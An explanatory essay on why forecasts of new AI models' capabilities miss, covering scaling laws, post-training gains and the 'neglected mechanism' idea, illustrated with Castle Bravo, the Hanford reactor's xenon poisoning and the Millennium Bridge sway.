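# Neglected mechanisms and capability surprises in forecasting what new AI models can do

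## Forecasting a model before it is trained, and what counts as a neglected mechanism

A forecast before training is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, made before its training starts. Developers want such forecasts because training is expensive, and governments want them because some abilities call for preparation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong. A capability is something a model can do, as shown by its results on a defined task. A capability surprise is a result well outside what a stated forecast or an explicit trend led people to expect.

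Long before AI, some large engineering surprises came from calculations that treated everything they included correctly but omitted a cause that mattered. The usual example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose explosion was far larger than predicted. Whether surprises about AI models are mistakes of this kind depends on how developers build a model, which quantities a forecaster computes, and what else can make a forecast wrong.

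### How developers build a model

Most of these models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides their development into stages. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the examples are text, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is called a base model.

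In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards good outputs. Human raters can supply the reward, or a program can when an answer in mathematics or code is easy to check. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, through software known as scaffolding or a harness. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

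A finished model can also do better when it uses more computation on each task (run-time compute), for instance by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the Safety Report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and run-time compute, and less from making models bigger. This makes forecasting before pretraining harder, because the forecaster has to guess at methods that the developer may not have chosen yet.

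### Why they want to know beforehand

One reason to forecast a model's capabilities before training it is to judge whether the training will be worth the cost. The Safety Report estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and gives projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argued that the regular improvement of models with size reduces the risk of such investments, even though nobody can predict precisely how well a model will do on a specific task.

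The difficulty of forecasting specific tasks is a problem for governments, because a ministry can't plan for a strategically important ability if it has no idea when that ability will appear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. They reached that judgement after training the models, and a usable forecast would have given them and everyone else more time.

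In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by how well the models predict text, and should base shared safety standards partly on that measure. He wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. How well such limits work depends on how closely a model's success at predicting text is connected to what it can do, and that connection is only one part of forecasting a new model's capabilities.

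### From compute to usefulness

Forecasters usually predict what a model will be good for in steps. They use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) to predict loss, loss to predict the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and the score to predict usefulness in the world. They can overlook a cause at any of these steps.

**Compute to loss.** Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

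L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.4 adds −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, to the sum. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is eᴸ, where L is the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for the regularity. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to small runs. If α were 0.1 (a value picked for illustration), every tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth. This is the best-behaved step in the chain. But the formula belongs to one recipe. A better training algorithm or a different mix of data changes the numbers in it, and the Safety Report cites an estimate that algorithms need two to six times less compute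 each year for the same performance. A forecaster who fits last year's recipe and ignores this will expect too little.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published series, which covers 13 models tested on text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line would have badly underestimated the later improvement. This doesn't show that the scaling law failed, because the published chart plots loss against date, not against training compute as Raschka would like. Without a compute chart, outsiders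 can't tell how much of the faster decline came from bigger runs, which a scaling law would have covered, and how much came from better methods, which it would not.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) describes the standard two-stage procedure for forecasting a benchmark score, which Meta used for its Llama 3 models. The developer first uses compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into the percentage of questions answered correctly. As the loss falls, the score stays near the guessing rate for a while, climbs steeply, and flattens near the top. On the steep part, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score.

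Loss seems to be a decent guide to how a family of similar models performs on a broad average of tests, but a poorer guide to a particular ability in a particular model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained under several strategies for stretching limited data, and found that their task results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found models with the same loss but different scores on MMLU and BBH, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also found that two models with equal compute but different training data got different scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that in machine translation, loss can keep falling while the translations get worse. These results may conflict partly because the first paper pooled accuracy over five tests,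 while the opposing results concern single tests.

The larger omission comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who ranked models by loss would also have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876 against roughly 0.90) but scored 137, according to Anthropic figures that 极客慢生活 (2026) relays in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

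Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the size of this omission in models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used only the base model's loss and the release date to predict each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The fit was close (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace at which the best open models improved over the period. A forecast from loss alone would therefore have missed roughly half of the progress among open models. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same share holds at the leading closed companies.

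The forecast in Pachocki's post shows how open this step still is. Pachocki writes that a model at a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics and that further "transformative capabilities" should follow at about 0.68–0.7, but does not name those capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

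A forecast could get a model's loss and test scores exactly right and still miss how useful the model will be. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release don't reliably predict what a system will do in practice. Some models have seen the test questions during training, and tests are also tidier than real work. In one study that the report cites, software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can.

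### Four reasons for a surprise

Suppose a driver tells a friend that a trip will take 40 minutes, and it takes 70. Four different things might have happened.

- The driver forgot that a street market closes the main road on Saturdays. This is a neglected mechanism: a cause left out of the forecast, or given no weight in it, whose effect proves large.
- The driver allowed ten minutes for traffic, and traffic took forty. This is a parameter error. The right cause is in the forecast, with the wrong size or rate.
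- The driver meant 40 minutes to the edge of town, and the friend timed the trip to the front door. What they measured changed between the forecast and the result.
- Every light was red. That is chance.

A forecaster lists some causes x, gives them sizes θ, and computes a result y = f(x, θ) + ε, where ε stands for luck. A parameter error is a wrong value in θ, and a neglected mechanism is a cause missing from x. Forecasters usually get the range around a forecast by asking how far θ and ε might vary. This method leaves out any cause missing from x, so the range can be narrow and wrong even when it is computed carefully.

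The line between the two errors is not sharp, because one could describe any neglected mechanism as a parameter set to zero. In practice, they differ in how to fix them. A driver who underrates traffic needs better data on traffic, whereas one who has never heard of the market needs to talk to somebody who lives there. A forecast can also neglect a mechanism that people know about. Reinforcement learning was already known when OpenAI trained o3, but a forecast from pretraining loss alone neglects it by giving it no weight.

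Changes in measurement are easy to overlook in AI because the measuring instruments are so new. The bend in OpenAI's loss curve may reflect such a change. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the bend is an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz reports a further concern, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it, but doubts that the bend is an artefact. In Ivanov's data on the open models, loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text gave much the same result. This is mild evidence against Ord's explanation, but it doesn't test OpenAI's own numbers.

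Chance distorts forecasts most at small scale. Small models score close to random on hard benchmarks, so a difference between two of them may be due to chance alone, and extrapolations from their scores are based on noise.

### Four questions for a case

It is easy, after a surprise, to find a cause that someone should have thought of. Four questions guard against that.

1. Did anyone state a number, with a range, beforehand?
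2. Did the result fall outside the range?
3. Has anyone identified an omitted cause, and who?
4. Could a test available at the time have shown it?

Without a forecast that gives a number and a range, the only evidence of a capability surprise is that people felt surprised, and people feel surprised by results that a sensible range would have included. An explicit trend is a weaker substitute for such a forecast because analysts often draw the trend line after seeing the result that departs from it.

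It matters who names the cause of a failed forecast, because the forecasters have reason to prefer a cause that nobody could have foreseen, and their critics have reason to prefer a foreseeable one. The cause can also be hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress and found that three of the measures had sped up. A separate line for reasoning models fitted those three best, with a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. That looks like the effect of a neglected mechanism, but heavier reinforcement learning, more run-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the curves can't be used to separate their effects.

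A surprise was avoidable if someone could have tested for it beforehand. Since GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, nobody needed a larger pretraining run to discover that better post-training would raise the score. A trial on an existing base model could have given at least a hint. If an effect appears only at a scale nobody has reached, no such trial is possible, and it would be unfair to call leaving it out of a forecast careless.

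### Upward and downward

AI capabilities can turn out higher or lower than expected. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the company's internal version of the capability index, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier, according to the reading of the company's graph in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The earlier trend of 15.7 points a year implied a rise of less than three points. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored one point above the old trend and within its error bars, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by a commenter on the same piece. The programmers' slowdown was a surprise in the downward direction, as was GPT-4.5 for anyone who had judged it by its loss.

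Most of the famous cases are still upward surprises, partly because an unexpectedly strong result can be dangerous, while an unexpectedly weak one is usually just a disappointment, which companies have little reason to publicise. Another reason is that an emergent ability is defined as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so it can only be an upward surprise.

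## Castle Bravo: the best-known case and the dispute over its cause

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Bravo, was the first in a series called Operation Castle. The device's designers, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear test.

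The usual explanation is that the fuel contained two isotopes (forms) of lithium, and the designers assumed that only one would react, but both did. If this is right, Bravo is an unusually pure example of a neglected mechanism.

Accounts differ on how far Castle Bravo exceeded its predicted yield. The historian Alex Wellerstein wrote in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013) that the highest prediction had been 6 megatons. A short account by Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 6 to 7, and others give 5 or a range of 4 to 8. Across these figures, the actual yield was between just under two and almost four times the forecast. The most reasonable figure to use is 6, which appears in the February 1954 schedule of the task force that ran the tests.

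### What people use the story for

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo in an argument about very unlikely catastrophes. They say that an expert's calculated probability of such a catastrophe holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and they give a formula for allowing for the chance that it isn't. They split the reasoning into a theory, a model and a calculation. To find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model (which bodies to include, where they are, how fast they are moving) and does the calculation. The paper counts Bravo as a failure of the model, which it defines broadly enough to cover both leaving something out and using the wrong value for something included.

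Bravo also appears in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. The piece is mostly about the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. Fermi had almost none of a modern reactor's safety measures, but he knew beforehand how the pile would behave and used his theory to decide where to stop. The piece uses Bravo to show that he could have been wrong. In its account, the isotope made Bravo's yield three times the forecast, and a similar unknown phenomenon in Fermi's pile could have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". It concludes that AI developers understand their models far less well than Fermi understood his reactor.

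Contributors to online forums on AI risk have drawn a closer parallel. One likened Bravo to retraining an AI system with a few small design changes and getting a dangerous superintelligence, when the developers had expected something slightly better than the last model. This overstates the similarity considerably. Bravo used a new kind of fuel, so nobody took it for a minor variation on an earlier device. The designers underestimated its 15-megaton yield, but explosions on that scale weren't new, since an American test called Mike had yielded 10.4 megatons in 1952.

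### Los Alamos physicists reject the isotope explanation

Bates and Chadwick (2024), two physicists at Los Alamos, dispute the usual explanation. Their paper, *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, mostly reviews what physicists knew about lithium in the 1940s and 1950s, but it ends with Bravo, and they write in the abstract that the isotope story "is false". Calculations with the laboratory's modern computer codes show that the neglected isotope added little to the yield. Because this contradicted a story that Los Alamos's internal documents repeat and that Harold Agnew, a former director, had told the author Richard Rhodes, Bates and Chadwick asked Livermore, the other American laboratory that designed such weapons, for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

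If they are right, the mistake is easy to understand, because most of the story is true. The calculations of the early 1950s did treat the isotope crudely. Nobody had studied the relevant reaction in detail before the test, and Los Alamos's estimate of its size rose steeply in the following months. Anyone looking for an omitted cause in the summer of 1954 would have found one. But an omitted cause explains a surprise only if it is big enough, and to find out whether it is, someone has to add it to the calculation and see how much the result changes.

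Bates and Chadwick don't know the real cause, but they speculate that the original calculation had other weaknesses, perhaps in the equations for how matter behaves under extreme conditions. If they are right, Bravo was closer to a parameter error than to a neglected mechanism. Few documents explain how people at the time resolved the discrepancy, and the two physicists think the full reason may never be known.

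Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because the calculations are in an internal Los Alamos report and the published article gives the conclusion without saying how many megatons the isotope added. The two laboratories have also worked on the same kinds of problem for seventy years, so they could share a mistake. Still, Bates and Chadwick are correcting their own laboratory's folklore, and they have no obvious reason to replace a tidy explanation with none. Their account is probably the better one, but it would be much stronger if they could publish the numbers.

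Wellerstein had already expressed some doubt about the story in 2013, when a reader asked him about a version in the historian Lorna Arnold's book on the British hydrogen bomb. In that version, the designers ignored the isotope, noticed their mistake, and sent a warning that reached the Pacific too late. Wellerstein didn't think Los Alamos could simply have ignored the isotope, since its plans for later tests meant it must have made at least rough calculations about it.

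The correction weakens some arguments that use Bravo more than others. It barely affects the argument by Ord and colleagues, because a wrong number inside the model is still a failure of the model. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* dates from a year after the correction but still uses the isotope explanation, so its example of an unknown phenomenon no longer works. Its broader point, that people with an excellent theory can be wrong by a factor of two and a half, still holds, and is arguably stronger because the cause remained unknown for seventy years.

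### The other five shots

People remember spectacular misses and forget good forecasts, so Bravo alone is weak evidence of how well the designers could predict yields. All six shots of Operation Castle together are better evidence. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a government history of the test, lists the measured yields. The forecasts below come from the task force's schedule as of February 1954 and the revised schedule it released on 14 April, after the first three shots.

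| Shot | Date (local) | February forecast (Mt) | April forecast (Mt) | Measured (Mt) | Measured ÷ February | Measured ÷ April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 1 March | 6 | – | 15 | 2.5 | – |
| Romeo | 27 March | 4 | – | 11 | 2.75 | – |
| Koon | 7 April | 1 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| Union | 26 April | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Yankee | 5 May | – | 9.5 | 13.5 | – | 1.4 |
| Nectar | 14 May | 1.8 | 1–3 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.6–1.7 |

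The April schedule gives new figures for Romeo (8 megatons) and Koon (1.5), but the task force had already fired both shots by then. Planners may have settled on those figures soon after Bravo, which would make them real forecasts, but the schedule's date doesn't show whether they did. Counting them would improve Romeo's ratio to about 1.4 and worsen Koon's to 0.07.

The device that the task force fired in the Yankee test in May has no February forecast because it was a replacement. The February forecast of 8 megatons was for the original device, which Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, and William Ogle, who led its scientific group, withdrew after Bravo's success made it obsolete. Graves explained that the withdrawn device might well have been the highest-yield device the United States had ever tested, which suggests that he no longer believed the 8-megaton forecast.

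That leaves five February forecasts that can be compared with results. Bravo and Romeo gave more than twice their predicted yields, Union gave about twice, Nectar came out almost exactly as predicted, and Koon gave about a tenth. Bravo's error was the third largest of the five by ratio, so it was typical of the series. Romeo, fired less than four weeks later, exceeded its forecast by a larger factor, but hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it. Bravo became famous because it was the biggest shot and because of its fallout downwind.

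The forecasts made after Bravo were better. The yields of Union and Nectar fell within their forecast ranges, and Yankee's was 1.4 times its forecast. Three shots is a very small sample, and the new ranges were wide (Nectar's upper limit was three times its lower one). Still, the planners had roughly doubled the Union forecast, and this worked even though Los Alamos did not have its improved estimate for the isotope until July. A forecaster who has just been wrong by a factor of two and a half can correct the next forecast without knowing why the last one was wrong, if the next case is similar. Koon, a Livermore device, was not similar to Bravo, and if the planners raised its forecast because of Bravo, they moved it in the wrong direction.

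### The fallout was a separate forecast

The task force also made an error in predicting Bravo's fallout, and that error did far more harm. Fallout is radioactive debris that drops out of the cloud after a nuclear explosion. Before each shot, forecasters mapped where a dangerous amount of it would land. They assumed a size and shape for the cloud and a fall rate of about 5,000 feet an hour for the particles, then used the predicted winds at each height to work out where the particles would come down.

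For Bravo, the forecasters took the source of fallout to be a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the bottom of the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet. They knew the cloud would rise higher, but they expected debris in the stratosphere to stay there for a long time, as fine dust from the volcano Krakatoa had in 1883. At the least, they expected it to take more than twelve hours to come down, by which time it would be thinly spread and much less radioactive. The earlier Mike test seemed to support this, since searchers had been able to account for only about 5% of its debris.

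According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the forecasters also added safety margins. They counted twelve hours of fallout, although past experience suggested six. They included particles down to 70 micrometres across, while earlier studies had stopped at 100. They also widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of the accepted 10. Even with these margins, they predicted that the inhabited atolls would be safe.

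Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of the cloud was 75 miles across and still growing. The cloud was full of pulverised coral, in grains big enough to fall fast. Samples from Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east, contained particles up to half a millimetre wide. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout began to reach the atoll's uninhabited northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion. The forecast had given almost no weight to the fallout's real source, a cloud about 100 miles wide in the stratosphere.

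So Bravo does contain a neglected mechanism, in the fallout forecast. The safety margins couldn't cover it because each one allowed for error in a quantity already in the calculation (hours, particle size, angle). Even if the forecasters had doubled every margin again, their calculation would still have assumed the wrong cloud.

The people of Rongelap first noticed the fallout at about ten in the morning. Billiet Edmond, the schoolteacher, let his pupils out at half past eleven, and they walked into a falling powder that stuck to people's skin and turned their hair and the leaves of the coconut trees white. The task force evacuated the islanders on 3 March, two days later. According to the aerial surveys that Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce, a person who had stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens of external radiation from Bravo. A person on Utirik, more than twice as far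 from the explosion, would have received about 22. These figures leave out whatever people swallowed or breathed in.

Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders. An often-cited lower figure, 239, covers only those on Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utirik. The fallout also reached 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik. Many of the Marshallese suffered long-term harm. Wellerstein notes that the land stayed contaminated for much longer than the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had guessed.

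The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* (Lucky Dragon). All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Wellerstein mentions Kunkle and Ristvet's suggestion that the man's medical treatment may have contributed to his death, but says he doesn't know enough to judge it. The public outcry helped lead to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

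People often treat the two errors as one. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), for instance, attributes the contamination to miscalculations about the yield. Kunkle and Ristvet argue instead that the high yield made the contamination worse, but that a 6-megaton explosion on the same spot would still have pushed a huge cloud into the stratosphere and contaminated the same atolls. They cite the 6.9-megaton Union test, which produced a cloud 45 miles wide in ten minutes.

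Their own table of doses offers some further support. The task force fired Koon on land, and it left about 6 roentgens on Rongelap despite yielding less than a hundredth as much as Bravo. Union was about sixty times as powerful as Koon but left only 3.4 roentgens. The task force fired it from a barge in deep water, where an explosion throws up much less solid debris. The winds differed on the two days, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that yield was a poor guide to how much fallout the islanders would get.

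### The four questions

Kunkle and Ristvet report that on 18 February 1954 the Los Alamos designers sent the task force a radiotelegram with their best estimate of the yield and an upper limit, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The actual yield, fifteen megatons, was within the limit. Ogle had already told his planners in December to keep aircraft and people far enough away for a yield even larger than that, which may have saved lives.

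This contradicts Wellerstein's statement that 6 megatons was the maximum. Kunkle and Ristvet's version is more credible, because they cite the telegram itself, and Wellerstein, who posted their history alongside his article, said he hadn't yet read all of it. By their account, Bravo's yield was two and a half times the best estimate but still within the stated range. The designers don deserve too much credit for this, because they attached no probability to the upper limit, and anyone can avoid being wrong by setting a limit high enough. But the people planning for Bravo's blast did have a usable warning.

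The fallout forecast was worse. The forecast map placed the inhabited atolls outside the danger zone, so the fallout that reached them was outside what the forecasters had allowed for.

The same laboratory has given two official or semi-official explanations for the yield error, and its current one is that the cause is unknown. False explanations for the fallout error appeared almost at once. On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted, a cause nobody could have controlled. This annoyed the task force's weather officers, with good reason, because the important winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. By the time Strauss spoke, the task force's scientists had worked out that the debris had come down from the stratosphere. They had finished their first detailed analysis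 within a week of the test.

Kunkle and Ristvet found that Navy scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern of a small Nevada test several months before Bravo. The scientists started from a 1.1-kiloton explosion, less than one ten-thousandth the size of Bravo, and their map put the inhabited atolls well clear of the danger. This contradicts Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who wrote that such scaling would have shown the atolls in danger and that the task force would then never have fired Bravo. Kunkle and Ristvet both worked for government bodies with a stake in the story, and their history defends the task force at many points, but on this point their evidence is a map made before the test.

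Until the cause is known, no one can say whether a test could have revealed the yield error beforehand. Physicists had measured the isotope's reaction by the end of 1954 and could have done so sooner. If Bates and Chadwick are right, an earlier measurement would have made little difference to the forecast.

The Mike test was a good opportunity to discover the fallout danger before Bravo. Wellerstein argues that Mike produced much the same contamination as Bravo, but that the wind carried it over open sea, while monitoring seems to have been confined to islands. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that debris might have fallen from the top of the cloud. The planners considered this possibility but treated it as academic. After Bravo, oceanographers took only about two months to devise a way to map fallout from seawater samples, and they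 used it on the Yankee test. They could probably have done the same for Mike if anyone had been worried enough about the 95% of its debris that was unaccounted for.

The task force had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship before firing Mike. It moved no islanders before Bravo, partly to save money and partly because so little of Mike's debris had been found.

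## Four other engineering and scientific miscalculations

A wartime reactor, a London footbridge, the ozone layer over Antarctica and the first jet airliner are better examples of neglected mechanisms than Castle Bravo's yield, which is a doubtful one. In each case, investigators found an omitted cause and had good evidence that its effect was large. The footbridge moved more than its designers expected, and the ozone loss was greater than scientists had forecast. The reactor's power and the airliner's working life were less than expected. These cases show how an omission can get past competent people who test their work, but not how common such omissions are, because all four are famous for what was left out.

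### The Hanford reactor and its spare channels

In September 1944 the chemical company DuPont started up the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. A uranium atom gives off neutrons when it splits, and the reactor keeps running only if enough of them split more atoms. The cooling water, aluminium tubes and control rods absorb some of the neutrons, so the designers used the measured absorption of each material to calculate how much fuel would make up for the loss. They calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 channels of fuel, according to Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*.

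At first the calculation looked very good, because the chain reaction started near zero power with almost the predicted amount of fuel. But within a few hours the reactor began to shut itself down. The operators added fuel, and it shut down again, more slowly. It finally held steady with fuel in about 1,950 channels.

The omitted cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as the fragments of split uranium atoms decay. Physicists measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons in units called barns. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked on the reactor, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that the highest value then known was about 50,000 barns. The value for xenon-135 is about 3.5 million. The gas builds up significantly only when a reactor runs at high power, so the measurements near zero power did not reveal it.

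The physicist John Wheeler identified the cause quickly, partly because he had already worried about something like it. Before the start-up, he had calculated that a fission product would be a serious problem only if its neutron-absorption cross-section exceeded about 150,000 barns, three times the largest then known. After the reactor shut down, he reasoned that the absorber must form from a parent substance and that the process must have a half-life of around twelve hours. Three pairs of substances fitted, and three teams calculated how the reactor's power would fall with each pair. The curve for xenon matched the record of the shutdown.

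So the forecast gave no weight to a cause that one of the project's own physicists had thought of. Babcock and Wheeler had even visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where a reactor was already running, to look for signs of an absorber building up, but the operators hadn't calibrated their instruments well enough to tell. Babcock could have insisted, but he needed their goodwill and let it drop.

The reactor could still run because DuPont had built it with 2,004 channels, about a third more than the calculation called for. Overcoming the xenon took roughly 450 of the extra 504. The participants and their colleagues have disagreed ever since about who deserves the credit.

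Bankoff, who also worked on the reactor, credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort, with insisting on the one-third overcapacity that was normal in chemical plants. In a reply under the same title, Weinberg (2004) explains that the physicist Eugene Wigner had designed a smaller reactor because uranium was scarce in 1942 and he had orders to manage with 200 tons, enough for 1,500 channels. The larger design needed about 50 tons more. Weinberg had heard that Enrico Fermi first suggested 2,004 channels and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* credits DuPont's engineers as a group and adds that some scientists had complained that they were too cautious.

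Babcock's account is the most detailed. One Saturday afternoon, he and Graves tried to persuade two of DuPont's manufacturing managers to allow more fuel. The fuel had to pass through shield blocks, which were about to leave the factory without the extra holes. Babcock argued that small changes, such as slightly thicker tubes and holes for instruments, kept using up the reactor's spare neutrons, and that no change ever left it with more. His argument didn't involve xenon, which nobody had yet identified as a problem. The factory could drill the extra fuel holes in about a week, so the managers agreed.

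These stories are largely compatible, since one person can suggest a change, another approve it and a third persuade the factory. Weinberg's version is second-hand and Babcock was speaking more than forty years later, so it is probably impossible to determine exactly how much credit each person deserves. But if Babcock remembered his argument correctly, the margin was more than a routine allowance. The engineers had noticed that they kept discovering small losses, and they assumed there would be more. A forecaster can also allow for further losses without knowing what they will be.

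Bankoff writes that if the xenon poisoning had not been overcome, the reactor would have been inoperable and an American invasion of Japan would probably have been necessary. Babcock thought that without the extra channels the reactor would have run at lower power, making perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day at first instead of the planned 250. Babcock's view is more plausible, because a reactor makes less xenon at lower power.

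Hanford's margin worked because extra fuel could replace the neutrons that xenon absorbed, and could have done so whatever the absorber was. The Castle Bravo fallout forecast had margins for hours and particle sizes, which did not help when the cloud was in the wrong part of the atmosphere. No one had derived Hanford's margin of one third from the properties of an unknown absorber, and a slightly stronger one would have used up all the spare channels.

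### The Millennium Bridge and its critical number

The London Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at a time. When the crowd was dense, the deck swung from side to side until many people had trouble walking and held on to the railings. The owners closed the bridge two days after it opened. Its vertical movements were within the limits the designers had predicted.

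People push a bridge sideways as they walk, but with only about a tenth of the force they exert downwards. Before 2000 engineers generally assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would cancel out. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, describe how they found out otherwise. They had volunteers walk on moving surfaces in two laboratories and then sent crowds across the bridge itself, starting with 100 people that July. The average sideways force from each walker turned out to be proportional to how fast the deck was already moving:

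F = K × V

where V is the deck's sideways velocity and K is a constant. A bridge also has some natural damping, which resists movement with a force c₀ × V. With N walkers, what is left of the resistance is

(c₀ − N × K) × V

This reaches zero when N = c₀/K. Below that number any swaying dies away. Above it the walkers put in more energy than the bridge can absorb, so each swing is bigger than the last until people can no longer walk normally. (The formula treats all walkers alike, though in reality those near the middle of a span have more effect than those near its ends.)

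In tests, the critical number was as low as about 160 people. The bridge had little damping. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reports a measured value of around 1% of critical damping, the level at which a structure returns to rest without swinging. On opening day the swaying was most common on the south span, at 0.77 cycles a second, and in the slowest movement of the centre span, at 0.49. It was less common on the north span, at 1.05.

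An ordinary trial can miss a threshold like this. If the designers had asked 100 people to stroll across before the opening, they would probably have seen nothing wrong. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith conclude that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds does not show how it will behave above the critical number. The change can be abrupt. On a footbridge in Portugal, roughly doubling the crowd from 73 to 145 people raised the peak sideways acceleration sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2 metres per second squared.

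But the bridge's damping falls before the crowd reaches the threshold for swaying. If the critical number is 160, then by the formula above 100 walkers remove more than 60% of the damping, and an engineer who measured it with 100 people on the deck could have predicted the problem. It is harder to know whether researchers can find a similar early sign for abilities that appear abruptly in large neural networks, because they have no equally simple formula for what to measure.

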